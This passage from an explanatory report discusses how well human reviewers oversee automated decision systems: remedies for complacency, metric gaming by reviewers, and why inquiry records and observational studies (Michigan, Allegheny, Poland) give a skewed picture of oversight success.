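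Their remedies include several described earlier, including seeded errors, regular work without AI and having users make their own judgment before they see the agent's. They also suggest that employers check the records for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This pattern is easy to measure but ambiguous, since a reviewer may speed up because she has become careless or because she has learned where to look. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people who know the measure can satisfy it without reviewing any better, for example by leaving each file open for longer.

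### Why failures dominate the record

When reviewers stop an error, they seldom leave more record of it than a changed entry in a file. Suppose reviewers across many offices face 100 dangerous errors in a year and stop 90. The other ten hurt people, and investigators examine all ten. In every case they will find a reviewer who failed, or no reviewer at all. Someone who read only their reports would conclude that oversight never works, although it worked nine times out of ten.

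Inquiries have a related weakness. Investigators know the outcome, so the warning signs look clearer to them than they did at the time. Investigators are good at establishing what a system did and what its managers knew, as in Tempe and Australia, but their inquiries don't show how often similar arrangements succeed. Michigan's review is more informative because it covered tens of thousands of cases, but it counted only people whom the state had accused. It doesn't show how much real fraud the system or the staff missed, so nobody can use it to calculate how accurate either was overall.

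In the observational studies, researchers often can't tell what the right answer was. De-Arteaga and her co-authors could tell when a displayed score had been miscalculated, but a correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction. The county also learned much less about families it did not investigate. Some of those children may have been in danger, but the data would make it look as though screeners had correctly declined a low-risk call. In Poland, researchers know how often doctors found an adenoma but not how many they missed.

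The evidence available to researchers also depends on which faults organisations admit. De-Arteaga and her co-authors remark that faults like Allegheny's are not uncommon, but that organisations are seldom open about them. A county that conceals its faults may have worse reviewers or worse software than Allegheny, and outsiders are least likely to see its records.
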